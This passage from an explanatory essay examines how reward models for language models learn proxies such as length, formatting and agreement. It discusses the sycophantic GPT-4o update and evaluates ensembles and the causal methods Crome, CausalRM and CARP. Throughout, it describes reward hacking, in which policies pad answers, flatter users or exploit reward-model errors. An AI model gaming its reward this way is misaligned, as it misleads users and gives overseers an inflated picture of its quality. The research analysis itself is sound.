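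Obicetrapib, NewAmsterdam Pharma's CETP inhibitor, is now going through this process. Taken alone, it lowers LDL by roughly 35% to 40%. *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) pooled data on 2,884 patients followed for a year to look for an effect on cardiovascular events. Fierce Biotech's *NewAmsterdam's stock rises on early sign cholesterol drug improves cardiovascular outcomes* reports that the company planned to discuss approval with regulators based on the evidence it had. To claim that the drug prevents heart attacks and strokes, the company would have to wait for PREVAIL, a trial in almost 10,000 people due to finish late in 2026.

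## Reward models for language models

Developers of language models want responses that are correct and useful, but for most requests nobody measures whether a response was either. Instead, they collect people's opinions about which of two responses is better. They fit a neural network called a reward model to these opinions, then use its scores to improve the language model.

Here, value is the quality of a response, and the indicators are features of its text, such as length, formatting, or whether it agrees with the user.

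### Fitting and optimizing a reward model

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual procedure. People read a prompt $x$ and two responses, and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of their picking $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

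Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model $r$ to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes $n$ responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers change the language model itself so that it writes higher-scoring responses. The language model is then called the policy, $\pi$, and the objective is

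$$\max_\pi \; E[r(x, y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy's responses drift from those of the original model, $\pi_0$. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this penalty can limit reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher scores without writing better responses, but doesn't correct errors in the reward model.

Best-of-n selection picks from responses the language model already writes. By the test in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, causal Goodhart should not arise there, although the other kinds can. RLHF changes how the model generates responses, so it can raise an indicator in a way that does not appear in the data.

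### How length becomes a target

A reward model has an advantage over the agent in the worked example because it receives the whole response. Two identical responses to the same prompt are equally good, whoever wrote them. A reward model that could determine quality perfectly from the text would not need length as a proxy for quality.

But real reward models read imperfectly. Suppose quality $Q$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the network extracts a noisy reading of it, $M = Q + \varepsilon_M$. In the training data, writers who know more also write more, so length is $L = Q + \varepsilon_L$. Both noises are independent with variance 1. (To keep the arithmetic simple, the network here predicts quality directly instead of people's choices.) The best prediction is

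$$E[Q \mid M, L] = \frac{M + L}{3}$$

This weight on length makes predictions more accurate on the training data. But a policy that pads its responses until $L$ rises by 3 gains one point of reward without improving them. If the network measured quality more accurately, with a noise variance of 0.1, the weight on length would fall to 1/12, but the same padding would still add a quarter of a point.

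A reward model can also learn to favor formatting and agreement, because both can correlate with response quality. Careful writers may use headings more often, and an accurate response to a user who is right will agree with the user.

In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, partly because most AI did not act in environments where it would be a problem. Policies that learn from reward models do act in such environments. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made an early systematic study of the problem, which people had previously shown mostly through anecdotes. They found that a reward model was more likely to learn the wrong reward if the data contained distractor features with no causal role, if the stated preferences were noisy, or if the model's inputs covered only part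 of the situation. Optimizing a wrongly learned reward tended to push the policy away from the reward model's training data and into situations where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

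OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In OpenAI's "early assessment", the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That would fit the earlier model of an agent with many indicators, where a mixture of indicators stops protecting value once the weights shift towards one that is easy to raise.

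But the account reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it doesn't establish how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift, and that it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, but it doesn't report a test either.

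The account also doesn't establish whether this was causal Goodhart. Perhaps agreement merely accompanied good responses in the feedback, and training then raised agreement without raising quality. In that case, users should have been disappointed. But a small number of users tried the new model before release in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different users, and they seemed to like it. This suggests that agreement itself causes approval. If so, the thumbs signal predicted approval correctly, and the problem was that approval isn't the same as value, as with the parents who rated a teaching programme more highly after a party. I think this second explanation fits the evidence better, though both could be partly true.

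OpenAI's deployment checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other evaluations and users' reactions looked good.

### Averaging several reward models

If five reward models each put a weight of 1/3 on length, so does their average. How much averaging helps therefore depends on how much the errors of separately trained reward models differ.

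Thomas Coste and three co-authors gave a hopeful answer in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They generated preference labels from a simulated "true" reward, which let them compare the learned rewards with it. They tried two cautious ways of combining the scores from an ensemble, a group of models that score the same response. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the mean score minus a penalty for the variance among members.

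Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both rules, and the plain mean, are limits or approximations of a single formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The expectation is over the members' scores. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to 0 gives the lowest score. If two members score a response 1 and 3, the mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and $\beta = 1$ gives 1.57. The formula goes below the mean only when members disagree, so if both members give a bad response a 3, it gives 3 for every $\beta$.

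Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much real reward models disagree, using human preferences and other human annotations. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and writing summaries consistent with a news article. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

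The 25 models were almost equally accurate on responses like those in the training data. The largest models, for example, averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Optimizing against the models made them diverge. When used to select the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave different results more than half the time in both the Reddit and the dialogue tasks. RLHF made their rankings diverge further, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. Models from the same pretraining run were more alike, and tended to overrate each other's top-ranked responses.

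Ensembles of five did better than single reward models, and ensembles with different pretraining did better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. (Before combining scores, the team had to put them on a common scale, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change any Bradley–Terry probability but can change which member gives the lowest score.) But the ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies still wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual consistency and too long when rewarded for general quality, and the dialogue policy overused formulaic answer formats. In one case, every member of an ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not answer the user.

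Later work explains how little a large ensemble may add. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider $J$ reward models whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.6 of a single model's, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. In one audit of real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. If their errors were equally large, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, and an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The models' errors may be somewhat less correlated than this, because the audit measured them against another learned model, and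 any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the members' scores alone. If every member scores padded responses 1 point higher, the scores would be the same whether padding improves responses by 1 point or does nothing and every member overrates it by 1 point. Only evidence about quality from outside the ensemble can show which is true.

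They then tested six ways of using five reward models on 120 school maths problems with known answers. A small language model that usually gets such problems wrong wrote 32 solutions to each. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, whereas choosing a correct solution whenever there was one would have given about 37%. The mean of five beat single reward models by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overestimation of the chosen solutions, and this effect was clearer. None of the other rules, including the lowest score, did reliably better than the mean. The test covered only selection, on one task with one weak language model, so it provides little evidence about RLHF with a strong one.

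Other successors reduce the compute that ensembles need or use their uncertainty differently. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges a mixture of specialized networks into one reward model, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) adds the members' disagreement to the policy's training objective. Neither change lets the ensemble detect an error that all its members make. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) similarly concludes that ensembles cannot eliminate reward hacking without additional information about responses unlike those in the training data. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still counts the question of when it is safe to optimize a learned reward among the most important open problems in the field.

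### Crome: training on targeted rewrites

One way to add such information is to create responses that the original data lack. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and on a few "causal attributes" of the answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. All other attributes are "spurious", and nobody has to list them. The method has five steps:

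1. A large language model names the causal attributes for the question.
2. It rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one of these attributes, changing as little else as possible. The better version of each pair gets the label "preferred".
3. The developers take pairs of answers, attach an unrelated question to each pair, and label the pair a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or is unsure about.
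5. They train a reward model on the original and new pairs together, with a penalty for unequal scores on the ties.

The ties are meant to stop the reward model from rewarding style. A long answer about volcanoes and a short one are equally useless to someone who asked about tax, so a reward model that favors length will score the pair incorrectly. Srivastava and colleagues also tried changing an answer's style while keeping its content, but the rewrites often changed the content too.

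A reward model can satisfy every tie and still reward padding, however. Suppose it multiplies its bonus for length by the answer's relevance to the question. Both answers about volcanoes then get no bonus, but on-topic answers still get one for being longer. The rewrites in step 2 would have to correct this, but they may not, because making an answer clearer or more complete often also makes it longer. Srivastava and colleagues prove that their rewrites approximately recover the true reward in an idealized model, but the proof assumes that spurious attributes are not effects of causal ones.

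Crome improved accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. With a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly, accuracy rose from 81.2% for an ordinary reward model to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs, reached 82.5%. Crome's largest gain over RRM was in safety, at 12 points. In some of the other comparisons, Crome did slightly worse than RRM on difficult chat questions. reWordBench changes the text of such response pairs in ways that should not affect their ranking, for example by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome beat RRM on 21 of its 23 kinds of change.

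Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome with best-of-n selection. With 32 candidates per prompt, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than the ordinary reward model's in 45% of cases and worse in 22%. The advantage grew with the number of candidates, which is encouraging because a larger pool contains more odd responses that a reward model might overrate. But these experiments did not train a policy against Crome's scores, so they don't show what happens when a policy can learn to produce responses that Crome overrates.

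### CausalRM: splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, do train policies. Their method, CausalRM, uses ordinary preference data and changes the network instead. A language model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, $h$. CausalRM then works as follows:

1. An encoder splits $h$ into a "causal" part, $z^c$, and a "non-causal" part, $z^{nc}$.
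2. The network calculates the reward from $z^c$ alone. A further penalty discourages $z^c$ from carrying more information than it needs.
3. A second predictor learns to guess people's preferences from $z^{nc}$, while training pushes the encoder to make those guesses fail.
4. A decoder has to rebuild $h$ from both parts, which keeps the encoder from discarding information.

These steps don't guarantee that the "causal" and "non-causal" parts match their labels. If longer responses won more often in the data, length helps to predict preferences. Step 3 then pushes information about length out of the non-causal part, while step 4 encourages the encoder to keep that information, which leaves only the causal part to hold it. The penalty in step 2 works against this, but it applies to every feature, whether or not the feature is a cause. As with any passive data, the comparisons alone don't show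 which predictive features are causes.

Even so, CausalRM did well. On mathematics, Yang and colleagues compared it with a standard reward model and two earlier methods, GoalRM and InfoRM. They measured how many response pairs each reward model ranked correctly, and then how many problems a policy solved after PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, had trained it on that reward model's scores. These are the results on the two problem sets used for training, GSM8K and MATH:

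| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly, both sets | Problems solved by the policy, both sets | Pairs ranked correctly, MATH | Problems solved by the policy, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before PPO) | – | 66.9% | – | 53.3% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 60.2% | 50.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 58.0% | 24.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 58.4% | 56.1% |

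The standard reward model ranked the most MATH pairs correctly, yet the policy trained with it solved fewer MATH problems than before training. InfoRM was within 2 points of the standard model on pairs from both sets, but its policy collapsed. During training, the reward InfoRM predicted diverged sharply from the share of problems its policy solved. A reward model's accuracy on existing pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a policy trained with it will behave.

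After training, CausalRM leads GoalRM by only 1.5 points, and by 1.1 points on problem sets from other sources. This is still better evidence than the benchmark scores, because correct answers in mathematics are easy to check. For open-ended dialogue, Yang and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-Max, to compare the policies' responses. It chose the response from CausalRM's policy in 55% of cases and the one from the standard reward model's policy in 12%. These figures are harder to interpret, because the judge may itself be biased by style. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

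Yang and colleagues also tested whether the reward depends on irrelevant features. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the others, then tested on pairs where the phrase did not predict which response was preferred. On the familiar data, the standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy, InfoRM lost 4.0, and CausalRM lost 1.7. The training objective does not ensure this result, since the phrase did predict preferences in training, but the result does come from an experiment that changed the feature.

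Their test of length is weaker because it only shows a correlation. They grouped existing maths solutions by length and found that CausalRM's average reward hardly varied between groups, whereas the other reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores. But they did not lengthen any solutions themselves, and the longer ones may belong to harder problems.

### CARP: reconstructing the prompt

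Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a response which addresses a prompt should allow somebody to work out what the prompt was. Their method, CARP, has three steps:

1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models.
2. Train a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the response. The responses to one prompt share their subject but differ in style, so style should be of little use to the decoder.
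3. Use the decoder's error, $s(x, y)$, to adjust the training of the reward model. A small error means that the response fits the prompt.

The effect is to subtract a multiple of the error from the ordinary reward:

$$r_{\text{CARP}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - k\, s(x, y)$$

To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite good responses to be longer or more sycophantic. The decoder's error was lower for the original 87.7% of the time. With one response per prompt, the figure was 79.3%, and collecting four times as many prompts raised it only to 83.3%, so having several responses to the same prompt helps. However, the decoder's error was lower for responses people had preferred than for those they had rejected only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. The error seems to measure whether a response is on topic and little else that people care about.

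On RewardBench, CARP raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. With a 2-billion-parameter model, CARP reached 74.5% and RRM 75.5%. The ordinary reward models in the two papers differ in their training data, so these figures don't show whether Crome or CARP is better. When Lu and colleagues compared lengthened and shortened versions of the same response, the ordinary reward model ranked the two versions in the same order in about three-quarters of the pairs, while CARP preferred each version almost equally often.

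The benefit was small when CARP chose the best of eight responses. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the uncorrected rate didn't change. The chosen responses were about 3% shorter.

Lu and colleagues do not report training a policy on CARP's scores with reinforcement learning, and there is reason to expect problems if one were trained this way. Relevance makes a response easy to trace back to its prompt, but a policy might make its responses easier to trace by restating the question at length, without making them more relevant. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may favour a response that is on topic but false.

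### Which features are irrelevant?

Each of these methods depends on an assumption about what should not affect the reward. Crome relies on a language model's list of good attributes. CARP discounts whatever doesn't help to identify the prompt. CausalRM has no list, but Yang and colleagues describe length and sycophancy as non-causal and treat low sensitivity to them as success.

The data cannot supply these judgements, because longer responses could win for quite different reasons:

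| Why longer responses win | Does adding words raise approval? | Does adding words raise value? |
|---|---|---|
| Writers who know more also write more | No | No |
| Raters take length as a sign of effort | Yes | No |
| The extra words explain a step that readers needed | Yes | Yes |

In every row, length predicts people's choices. Lengthening responses at random and asking new raters to compare them would distinguish the top row from the other two. It would not distinguish the middle row from the bottom one, because the raters report only approval. That would require measuring a different outcome, such as whether readers can solve a similar problem afterwards.

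Yang and colleagues define spurious features as ones that are not causally related to people's labels. Length causes the labels in the middle row, so it is not spurious by that definition. A reward model that kept length as a feature would describe the raters correctly but still teach a policy to pad its responses. Srivastava and colleagues define spurious attributes as ones that do not determine quality. This definition is closer to value, but preference data cannot show which attributes meet it.

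In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) proposes randomly assigning response templates, which fix the format independently of the content, to isolate the effect of quality on preferences. His method requires the templates to affect preferences only through quality. But a template changes the format by design, so the method seems better suited to measuring how much people like the format.

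Whether a longer response is better may depend on what makes it longer. As with weight loss, there are many ways to produce the same change. A policy can add a worked example, a warning, or three sentences that repeat the introduction. Suppose 100 extra words raise approval by 0.3 on average, of which 0.1 comes from useful explanation and 0.2 from an impression of effort. A reward model that ignores length may fail to reward the useful explanation, while one that keeps the full 0.3 also rewards padding.

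Which features matter also depends on the request. A table is usually irrelevant decoration, but not if the user asked for one. Similarly, a response should usually address what the prompt asks for, but a refusal is better if the request is harmful, and CARP's decoder can treat a refusal as off topic. Lu and colleagues switched their adjustment off for about 7% of the training pairs to reduce this problem, but accuracy on safety still fell, from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one.

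The planted phrase in the CausalRM test avoids all these difficulties because the researchers put it there and knew it meant nothing. Ordinary sycophancy is harder to isolate. A response that wrongly assures a user that their plan is sound differs from an honest one in content, so a reward model needs some information about the plan to tell them apart.

Developers can check a judgment about irrelevance most easily in subjects like mathematics, where they can compare the policy's answers with the correct ones. But in those subjects they could also reward correct answers directly, so they would have less need for a reward model.
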